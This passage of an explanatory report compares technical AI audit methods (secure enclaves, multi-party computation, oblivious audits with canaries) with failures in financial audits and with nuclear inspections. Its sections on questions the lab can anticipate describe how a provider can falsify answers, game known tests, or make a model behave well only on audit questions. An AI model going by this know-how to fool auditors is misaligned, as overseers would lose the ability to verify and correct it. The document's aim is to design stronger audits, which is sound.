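Relying on these audits also means trusting their software. Anthropic, which would itself be subject to such audits, has published FlashProve's code and computer-checked proofs that the protocol is sound. Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

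None of these proofs keeps Birch's questions secret from Alder, because Alder has to run the model on them and can read them. If Alder commits to the model before seeing the questions, it can't adapt that model to them, but it can train its next model on them, so each question can be used in only one audit.

### Splitting the model among several computers

MPC would hide the questions as well. Alder would split its weights into shares, Birch would split its questions, and computers run by different organisations would work out the score from the shares. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that this adds significant overhead, much of it from communication between the parties. The computers can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, but they must wait for one another at most other steps in a language model. Suppose a model has 60 layers,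 each layer needs 20 rounds of messages, and a round takes 50 milliseconds. Waiting alone would take a minute per token, or more than eight hours for a 500-token answer.

PUMA, a 2023 system that uses secure multi-party computation (MPC) among three parties, took about five minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 10,000 one-letter answers would take about 35 days. Newer systems may be faster, but MPC still looks better suited to adding up incident counts than to testing a leading lab's largest model.

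### An audit inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that encrypts its own memory, so that in principle even the machine's owner can't read what is running there. The chip also holds a signing key that it never releases. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype audit that uses both features. With Alder and Birch as the main parties, the audit would run as follows.

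1. Alder and Birch both read the audit program and agree on what it may output, say a single score. They record the program's fingerprint.
2. The enclave starts the program and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint of the loaded software and the public key.
3. Alder and Birch each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they recorded. If Alder had slipped in a program that copies the tests, the fingerprints would differ and Birch would stop here.
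4. Alder encrypts its weights with the enclave's key and sends them in. Birch does the same with its hidden tests.
5. The enclave decrypts both and runs the tests in a sandbox, which prevents malicious code in either package from interfering with the rest.
6. Only the score leaves, with a second attestation that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the program and the tests. A public log stores the attestation. The enclave has no permanent storage, so shutting it down erases the rest.

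Customers can then check that they are getting the audited model. Alder would run its public service in enclaves that start only if the fingerprint of the weights matches the log, and each reply would carry an attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, while the same model on a GPU without an enclave produced 202. At those rates, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with eight minutes and 12 cents on the GPU. Most of the slowdown came from using an ordinary processor, which produced only 2.04 tokens a second even without the enclave. The researchers expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. However, the largest models need an enclave that spans several GPUs, and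 in 2025 the researchers found no support for one.

The model also had to be compressed to fit in the enclave's limited memory. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed version scored 51.4%, while the full-precision version on the GPU scored 58.9%. A similar loss on a test of weapons knowledge would make a model look safer than it is.

There are few other trials to compare. Schnabl and colleagues mention a 2023 enclave evaluation by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, but consider it neither general nor reproducible enough. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which compares the main techniques, recommends zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits where the evidence should depend on cryptography alone and be possible to recheck later, and enclaves where both sides agree to trust the hardware.

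### The chip maker and the machine room

Song points out that an attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from its physical behaviour. Anyone who holds the master keys could sign a false attestation. The chip maker may not be neutral, since Google, for example, both designs AI chips and trains leading models.

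Physical access is another weakness. In 2024 and 2025, researchers with physical access to a server defeated the protections on several widely used server chips, using equipment that cost from about $10 to under $1,000. These results cast doubt on Schnabl and colleagues' expectation that memory encryption will keep out an attacker who can touch the machine. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" among the threats that the enclaves on its H100 chips are not designed to stop.

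The location of the machine therefore matters as much as its design. If it is in Alder's data centre, Alder's staff could try to read the hidden tests or forge a passing score. If it is in Birch's office, one bribed employee might extract the weights. A site run by a third party, with cameras and seals that both sides inspect, would be safer than either, although it adds another organisation that could fail.

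Running the same audit on chips from several makers makes the result harder to forge, because someone would have to break every chip to make them all give the same false result. But each chip also receives the weights and the tests, so breaking any one of them leaks both. Hiring several auditors involves the same tradeoff.

The signatures also have to stay secure for years. A court might need to know in 2032 whether Alder's model passed its audit in 2026. If somebody has broken the signature scheme by then, anyone can forge an attestation with an old date, and Alder can dismiss a genuine one as a forgery. The weaknesses in deployed cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this a practical concern. The labs didn't name the algorithms, so auditors can't tell whether their own signatures are affected. Both labs have brought forward their switch to the newer post-quantum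 standards to the first half of 2027, and auditors who sign long-lived reports have good reason to switch too.

Old attestations need a separate remedy. An auditor can record a hash of each one now in a public log that many organisations copy, so that a later forger would have to change every copy. This method relies on hash functions, as do the proofs in FlashProve and Sable. The short proofs in zkLLM use a different kind of mathematics, which a large quantum computer could break.

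### Questions the lab can anticipate

A lab that knows the test questions can change its answers to them without changing the model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what they turned up, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

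Their own work concerns discrimination audits of models that answer yes or no. The auditor measures the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions and fails the provider if the gap exceeds a limit. To hide a gap that exceeds the limit by *e*, a provider that knows the questions must falsify at least *e* × *n*ₘᵢₙ answers, where *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the test. With 400 questions split evenly between the groups, hiding an excess of one percentage point takes two false answers.

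In an oblivious audit, the provider can't tell which of its answers the auditor will read. The two sides agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the provider answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then fetches a random subset through private information retrieval, a form of encrypted lookup that hides which entries the auditor requested. A lookup in a one-gigabyte database takes about 0.12 seconds. The auditor reads no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so the provider reveals no more about its model.

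The auditor also plants some canaries, questions whose true answers it already knows, for instance from using the public service. If the provider falsifies *m* of *n* answers and fails to recognise a canary with probability *q*, then *k* canaries expose it with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

Godinot and colleagues applied this to three datasets, assuming the provider wants to hide half of its unfairness. The table gives their results for racial bias in predictions about American criminal defendants, with 50 canaries.

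| | Provider knows the test | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| False answers needed | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 |
| Share of answers that are false | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Chance of detection | 68% | 90% |

Random sampling doubles the share of false answers. A provider that knows the test can bring the gap exactly to the limit, but one that doesn't know which answers count must leave a margin for an unlucky draw. In this example, even removing the entire gap doesn't guarantee a pass. On a set of social media posts, where the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up 8% of the data, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. These percentages are calculated from the formulas for an optimal cheat and are not a record of how often the method has caught a real one.

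The provider still knows that an audit is under way and knows every candidate question, so this method conceals less than posing as an ordinary customer. The provider can make the model behave well on the whole candidate set and badly elsewhere. An audit for dangerous capabilities would also have to show the provider thousands of sensitive prompts. Running the model on encrypted questions would avoid this, but Godinot and colleagues consider it too slow and too dependent on changes to the model.

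Canaries work only if their answers stay private. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proved that an auditor who relies on public reference data can always be fooled. The auditor checks that the provider's answers are fair and that they are plausible, meaning close enough to the known correct answers. A provider with the same reference data can search for answers that pass both checks. Such answers exist whenever a fair and plausible model is possible. If no such model were possible, the auditor could fail the provider without querying it.

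Private reference data helps, but only partly. In experiments on US census records and photographs of celebrities, a dishonest provider could use standard tools for correcting unfair models to hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the auditor's sample from 100 to 5,000, the amount the provider could hide fell to zero for recognising smiles but levelled off above zero in the other cases. Smiles are easy to classify, so honest models rarely disagree about them and false answers stand out. On harder tasks, the provider can pass off its lies as ordinary errors. Many safety questions are hard in this way, such as whether a model's advice would really help somebody build a weapon.

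### Investigations that don't fit in a program

Outputs alone may not be enough to catch these lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated developers who sometimes passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. In tests on 1,500 small classifiers, access to the models' internal activity was decisive for detecting the swap. For spotting lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, access to a single internal layer was crucial and deeper access added little. Birch can still use this evidence without seeing the weights, because an enclave can run a program that reads the model's internals and outputs only a verdict.

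The program still has to be written before the audit begins. Suppose the enclave reports three failures in a hundred tests. Birch will want to read those three transcripts, vary the prompts and ask for the training records. Each follow-up needs a new program or a broader output, and Alder has to approve it, so Alder learns in advance what Birch suspects and can refuse. Each additional output can also reveal more about the model. None of these methods can replace the access to staff that Chiodo considers essential. An attestation can establish which model ran and what it scored, but somebody has to interview the engineers to find out why they released it after a bad result.

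## Accounting audits that failed and the reforms that followed

Financial auditors already have most of the access that AI auditors are asking for. They read internal records, question staff and come back every year, and the law requires listed companies to be audited. Some auditors have still missed enormous frauds, or seen the warning signs and signed off on the accounts anyway.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

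Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of using partnerships it controlled to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited those accounts and also sold Enron advice on the partnerships.

According to a 2002 report by a U.S. Senate subcommittee, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Andersen earned $5.7 million on top of the audit fees for advice on two sets of partnerships, LJM and Chewco. It also advised on four deals called the Raptors, which Enron presented as insurance against falls in the value of its investments. Enron's own shares backed most of this insurance, so it weakened as the share price fell. Enron still used the Raptors to hide almost $1 billion of losses in a year.

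Andersen's auditors therefore had to judge accounting that their colleagues had helped design. Enron called this an "integrated audit", and its directors took comfort in how well Andersen knew the company. A former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, told the senators it was a "terrible idea".

Fox News (2015) describes a February 2001 meeting at which Andersen staff discussed conflicts of interest at Enron, estimated that fees could reach $100 million a year, and concluded that they could manage the risks. In March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work. Enron's directors told investigators that Andersen had never passed on its concerns, but none of the audit committee members interviewed had phoned Andersen to ask. The committee's chairman conceded that auditors who admitted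 to being too close to management "would not last very long".

Andersen's handling of the Enron audit looks more like tacit collusion than capture, since some people at the firm knew that the accounting was doubtful. It was a terrible bargain for the firm, because even $100 million a year from Enron was little more than 1% of its worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. The partners on the Enron account had much more of their own standing at stake. A cap on the share of an AI auditor's income from any one lab would miss this kind of dependence, because one team can come to depend on a lab even when the organisation as a whole has many clients.

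Andersen staff shredded tons of Enron documents in the autumn of 2001. According to the chronology in the Los Angeles Times' *White-Collar Prosecutions May Face Higher Hurdle*, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, the firm stopped auditing public companies in August, and a court fined it $500,000 in October. The fine mattered little because clients had left as soon as prosecutors charged the firm. Greenhouse's *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* reports that its US workforce shrank from 28,000 to a skeleton crew. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction on 31 May 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains that the trial judge should have told the jury that the offence requires consciousness of wrongdoing.

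Andersen's collapse left four large firms to audit most of the stock market, which makes it harder to threaten any of them with closure. A regulator of AI audits would face the same difficulty from the start, because there are so few AI auditors.

### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

Pressure from a client can also lead an inspector to issue a false safety certificate. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, the Brazilian arm of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, working for the mine's owner, Vale, had certified the dam as stable.

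TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, meaning the dam was about 9% stronger than the load on it. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. One of the engineers predicted, in emails that Brazilian investigators later obtained, that the dam would not pass the analysis and that Vale would press them to sign anyway. In January 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and alleged the firm wanted to protect its other business with Vale. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, in compensation.

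The certificate of stability showed only that the dam had passed, not how thin the margin was. If TÜV SÜD had been required to publish the safety factor of 1.09 next to the recommended 1.3, other engineers could have objected before the dam failed. AI auditors could likewise publish how far a model's score lies below a danger threshold, at least where the number would not help an attacker.

### EY and Wirecard

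Wirecard was a German payments company that reported €1.9 billion of cash that did not exist. heise online's *Wirecard scandal* reports that EY audited the company from 2009 to 2019 and issued unqualified opinions, which approve accounts without reservation. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020. About a quarter of its reported assets were missing, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), and creditors have claimed about €15.4 billion.

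The money was supposedly in escrow accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard at banks in Asia. The standard way to check a bank balance is to write to the bank and have it reply directly to the auditor. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not done this for three years with a Singapore bank said to hold much of the cash, and had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

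Even an honest auditor can fail in this way, by accepting evidence that the company being audited could have forged. An auditor checking how much computing power an AI lab used for a training run faces the same risk if it reads only the lab's own logs. If the lab rents its machines, the auditor could ask the cloud company for the bill. Many labs also run their own data centres, and outside records for those, such as the electricity supplier's, would be less precise.

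Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. The courts have been much slower. In February 2025 a Bavarian court ruled in EY's favour, which Poltz (2025), in *Wirecard scandal*, reported as a finding that EY was not liable. Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025) explains that the court decided only that the test case for thousands of investors was the wrong place to settle the claims against EY. Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed the result in October 2026. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that the investors' lawyers welcomed the decision because the individual lawsuits can now resume.

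Wirecard's insolvency administrator is seeking €1.5 billion from EY and has won access to its files. In the criminal trial over the fraud, the Munich court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* (2026). US investors dropped their own case against Wirecard in November 2025, telling the court there was no money to recover (Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery Money Fizzles Out* (2025)). More than six years after the collapse, it is still unclear whether EY must compensate shareholders. Auditors may not give much weight to a judgment that far away when deciding whether to make an awkward phone call.

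### BF Borgers

Some auditors charge for signing off accounts they haven't audited. In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged BF Borgers, an American firm, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, over audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. On the owner's instructions, staff copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers described planning meetings and reviews that never happened. The firm had 369 clients in that period, and at least three quarters of those clients' filings relied on work that broke US auditing standards.

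BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Together, the payments came to about $9,300 per filing, so their permanent ban from auditing public companies was probably the heavier punishment.

The SEC also accused the firm of lying to its clients about the quality of its work. That account makes the clients victims, but some may have been content with an auditor who asked so little of them. A client that wants an audit only because the law requires one has no reason to pay for thoroughness. The pollution audits in Gujarat had the same problem before the trial there. Anyone who compared one year's audit papers with the next could easily have spotted the copying, but investors see only the signed opinion.

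### KPMG and the stolen inspection list

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviews those papers. Congress created this non-profit corporation after Enron, and the SEC oversees it. As a back-check on financial auditors, the PCAOB re-examines a selection of each firm's audits. It keeps the selection secret until shortly before an inspection to stop firms from tidying their files.

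KPMG was doing badly in these inspections, receiving about twice as many negative comments as its competitors in 2014. *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes how it responded. KPMG recruited PCAOB staff, which was legal, but one recruit, Brian Sweet, supplied the confidential list of KPMG audits chosen for inspection in 2015. In 2016 Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, passed on some of that year's selections through Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG. In early 2017 Wada, who had been passed over for promotion, gave Holder the full list for that year, calling it the "grocery list". Wada also sent Holder a CV and asked for help getting a job at KPMG.

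A small group at KPMG used the lists to strengthen the files of the selected audits after the reports had gone out. They gave the partners in charge of those audits a false reason for the extra work. The scheme came to light in 2017 through a KPMG partner, not through any control at the PCAOB. She learned from Sweet that one of her audits was on the list and reported it to her supervisor.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in June 2019 and admitted the facts. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) reports that KPMG auditors had also shared answers to training exams, some of them required by an earlier SEC order. Some auditors lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and passed with less than 25% of the answers right. The PCAOB has since fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for exam cheating, the largest penalty the PCAOB has ever imposed.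 These cases suggest that training certificates are weak evidence of an auditor's competence or honesty.

Courts later threw out the criminal convictions. A jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner, David Middendorf, of wire fraud in March 2019, and a judge sentenced Wada to nine months in prison and Middendorf to a year and a day. Wire fraud requires the theft of property, and in 2022 an appeals court ruled in a different case that advance news of a regulator's plans is not property. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) reports that the government then conceded that its evidence was insufficient and asked to drop the charges. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that by March 2024 the courts had also thrown out the convictions of Holder, who had already served eight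 months, and of Sweet and two others who had pleaded guilty.

A law on AI audits should therefore make leaking an inspection plan an offence in itself. Two technical changes would make such a leak less useful. The overseer could choose some of the audits it inspects at random on the morning of the visit, so that no list of them exists beforehand. Auditors could also submit a cryptographic hash of each file when they close it, which would expose any later change even if the plan leaked.

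### The reforms after Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The European Union tightened its own rules in 2014.

| Reform | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on other services | The auditor may not sell the client a listed set of services, including bookkeeping, designing financial systems and internal audit | A similar list, plus a cap on fees for permitted services at 70% of the average audit fee |
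| Audit committee | Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor | A committee, mostly independent, recommends and monitors the auditor |
| Partner rotation | The lead partner steps down after five years | After seven years |
| Firm rotation | None | After ten years, with extensions to 20 after a public tender or 24 with a joint audit |
| Joint audit | None | Optional, but France requires two auditors for corporate groups |
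| Inspection of auditors | PCAOB | National regulators |

None of these rules assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common pool. The audit committee comes closest, because it takes the choice of auditor away from the managers whose figures are being audited. But the company still pays the directors on the committee, and Enron had an audit committee. The Senate report found that a majority of Enron's outside directors had other financial ties to the company, such as consulting fees or donations to institutions they ran.

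Beyond Enron, the evidence for banning auditors from selling other services to their clients is mixed. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared American companies that had to restate their accounts (publish corrected versions) with similar companies that did not. It found no significant link between restatements and the fees auditors earned from two services the Act had banned, designing financial systems and doing internal audits. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor restated less often, perhaps because the auditor learned more about them. Companies that bought other, unspecified services restated somewhat more often.

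This is weak evidence that such services are harmless. A restatement happens only when somebody finds the error, so an auditor who hides an error looks like a good auditor in these data. The bans also do little harm where other firms can give the same advice. An AI lab that wants help building its safeguards could buy it from an organisation other than its auditor, although that may disqualify one of the few organisations able to audit it.

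### Rotating partners and firms

Studies of rotation mostly measure audit quality indirectly. One measure is how often auditors issue a going-concern warning, a warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Another is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that comes from estimates instead of cash received, and unusually large ones can be a sign that managers are inflating profits.

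Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, studied Australian companies in 1995, before partner rotation was compulsory there. Partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to issue a going-concern warning about a company in trouble, but their clients did not have larger abnormal accruals.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, measured audit quality more directly, using Chinese data on the corrections auditors made to clients' draft accounts before publication. Auditors made significantly more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. A new partner who looks harder could explain the later increase. The earlier increase suggests that partners become more careful when they know a successor will soon read their files.

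American data don't show the same benefit. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used PCAOB records on many listed companies. They found no evidence that audit quality declined over a partner's term and little sign that new partners brought a fresh look. Audit hours did fall over the term while fees rose, so audits became more profitable. Five years may be too short for quality to suffer, and large firms prepare these handovers carefully. The new partner also has a stake in the same firm and may be reluctant to expose a colleague's old mistake.

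Changing the whole firm should avoid that last problem, but it loses more knowledge. Italy has required it since 1975, with a nine-year limit. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in the first year for a fee about 16% lower, then charged more in later years. Abnormal accruals suggested that audit quality was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the term. The PCAOB raised the idea of compulsory firm rotation in the United States in 2011 but dropped it after strong opposition.

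These averages can miss cases like Wirecard. EY approved the company's accounts for a decade, while KPMG, brought in for a special investigation, reported within about six months that it could not verify the cash. KPMG knew which allegations to investigate, but a newly rotated auditor would not. Still, a rule that slightly worsens the typical audit might be worth having if it occasionally exposes a catastrophe, and studies of average accruals are bad at detecting such rare benefits.

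For AI audits, the results support changing the people who do the audit before changing the organisation they work for. Replacing the partner does not expose the lab's secrets to another organisation, and the Chinese evidence suggests that announcing the handover date may improve the outgoing partner's work in the final year.

### Two auditors for one set of accounts

In a joint audit, two firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion. Economic theory does not clearly favour joint audits. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, modelled a large firm paired with a small one and found that quality may fall, because each firm bears the whole cost of its own effort but shares the benefit, and so is tempted to leave the hard work to the other.

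Joint audits have had mixed results in the countries that have tried them. In *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?*, Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues (2012) found that Swedish companies that voluntarily hired two auditors paid more, reported profits more cautiously and had smaller abnormal accruals. But the second auditor may not have caused these differences in reporting, since careful companies may be more likely both to hire one and to keep better accounts.

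Denmark abolished compulsory joint audits in 2005, which allows a comparison that depends less on volunteers. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, found that joint audits had cost more but found no significant difference in abnormal accruals. André, Broye and colleagues (2016), in *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?*, similarly found that French companies paid higher audit fees than British and Italian ones but had no better accruals.

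These null results come from joint audits, in which two auditors split the work and sign one report, so often only one of them has examined a given account in detail. They don't count against Kofman and Lawarrée's model, which relies on two separate reports and a reward for whoever contradicts a false one. The AI equivalent of a joint audit would be two evaluators who divide up the tests and publish a common verdict, which would hide any disagreement between them.

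### The PCAOB's results and its position in 2026

The law requires the PCAOB to inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years, and to publish a report on each inspection. The best evidence that inspections help comes from countries that refused to let the PCAOB in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The countries differ in other ways, but the study suggests that the prospect of inspection changes what auditors report.

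The main published measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest figures, which cover parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
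| Other US firms with over 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 18 of 64 EY audits in 2024 and in three of 64 in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the probability of so large a drop occurring by chance at 1 in 6,000. The post suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculative, that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The House of Representatives also passed a bill to abolish the PCAOB, though the Senate removed that provision. In addition, firms can challenge draft findings before publication, in a process that is confidential by law.

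Other evidence is mixed. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It rose to 26% in 2022, when Erica Williams became chair, and fell to 8% in 2025, the year she left. Enforcement also dropped. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases about audits in 2025 before she left in July and five afterwards. But the rate had already started falling under Williams, to 20% in 2024. Firms outside the big networks also improved sharply, despite having less political influence. The network firms abroad got slightly worse, which is hard to reconcile with leniency towards everyone.

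A team from outside the PCAOB could grade a mixture of audit files from 2023 and 2025, without knowing which year each came from, to find out whether audits improved or the PCAOB's oversight weakened. If the newer files were better, they would get higher grades. The confidentiality rules that protect the firms make such a test difficult, so the public can't tell which explanation is right.

Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to make more use of the firms' own internal assessments when deciding where to look. Logothetis said this could let the PCAOB inspect more audits. It would also give the firms some influence over which of their audits are inspected, and KPMG has already shown how valuable it is for a firm to know those selections in advance. Selecting a sizeable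 share of the audits at random would limit the harm.

### What a deficiency means

A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The opinion may still be correct. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency "does not necessarily mean" that the audited company's accounts are materially misstated.

Deficient audits are much more common than accounts known to be false. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own body, notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement. At a deficiency rate of 13%, about 40 of those audits were deficient. The industry has an interest in a low restatement count, and some errors may not have been found yet.

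An auditor can also follow every required step and still miss a skilful fraud. A regulator for AI auditors would need to publish how often auditors' conclusions lacked evidence and how often they later proved wrong.

### Why scandals don't give a failure rate

Deficiency rates don't measure how often audits fail overall, because the PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects based on risk. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits that inspectors selected in 2025, but that figure can't be taken as the rate for all brokerages.

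Scandals are an even worse guide to how often audits fail. Suppose 10,000 audits produce ten known failures. The failure rate is 0.1% if every failure comes to light, but 2% if only one in twenty does, and the list of scandals is the same in both cases. The list also over-represents companies that collapsed, since a company that lies about its profits and then recovers may never be investigated.

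A scandal doesn't show that the audit firm involved was worse than its rivals. Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, examined restatements by more than 1,000 large companies from 1997 to 2001 and found no significant difference in restatements between Andersen's clients and those of the other big firms.

Andersen's collapse made it possible to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. All its clients had to find new auditors at about the same time, and those auditors, along with investors and the press, had good reason to look hard at the old accounts. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024) compared the frauds that came to light at these companies with those at companies that had used other auditors. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American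 companies are committing securities fraud in any given year. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which Eisenberg and Macey's result supports. It also assumes that the extra scrutiny found every fraud, so the hidden share could be larger.

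## Nuclear and weapons inspection

Weapons inspectors face a more suspicious host than accountants do. The state may be hiding something or may suspect the inspectors of spying, and some of what they see could help another country build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has worked under these conditions for more than sixty years.

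### What the safeguards agreements allow

Inspection agreements usually follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Many states have added a stronger protocol, INFCIRC/540, which opens more places to inspectors. The UK government's version, *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2005), covers less than most because Britain has nuclear weapons, but its provisions for distrust of inspectors are much the same.

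A state can refuse any individual inspector. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's director general sends the state the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The state then has 30 days to accept or decline, and it can withdraw its consent later. The Additional Protocol changes the default by treating an inspector as accepted unless the state rejects them within three months.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency must keep what they learn confidential. The agency may pass specific information only to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, and to staff who need it for their work. It needs a Board decision and the consent of the states concerned to publish even summary figures. A similar clause in an AI audit would protect a lab's secrets well but give the public almost no information.

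The agreements also limit what inspectors can take away. Inspectors can study especially sensitive designs on the state's premises but can't take copies, and the state can send escorts with them as long as this doesn't delay them. Under the protocol, a state can ask for managed access, which might mean covering a machine or keeping inspectors to a fixed route. These limits must not stop the agency from answering the question it came to settle. Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design, and in 2004, after a long dispute, the agency accepted an arrangement that kept part of the centrifuges hidden.

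Between visits, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, but doesn't prevent it. Cameras are useful only if the inspectors get the recordings. From February 2021, Iran let some IAEA cameras run but kept the recordings, promising to release them if the United States lifted sanctions. It never released them, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras. A lab that held the only copy of its auditor's logs could likewise withhold them or set conditions for their release.

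Inspectors can ask for duplicates of the samples a plant takes to account for its nuclear material. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths that pick up traces of uranium and plutonium. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* describes how the agency removes the country and site from each sample's label and sends the sample to some of 18 accredited laboratories in its member states and Euratom, Europe's nuclear agency. A technician who doesn't know where a sample came from can't leak a finding about a particular country or adjust the result to suit one. The agency also mixes in control samples with known contents to check the laboratories' work. AI auditors could send transcripts to outside graders with the AI lab's name removed and some known cases mixed in, although a grader might recognise a model from its style.

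For each area of a plant, the agency reports how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. If it can't verify that nothing has gone missing, the Board can report the state to other governments on that ground alone. A state that obstructs inspectors can therefore still be reported, whereas a lab could avoid an adverse finding by letting a voluntary audit lapse.

### Iran's rejection of experienced inspectors

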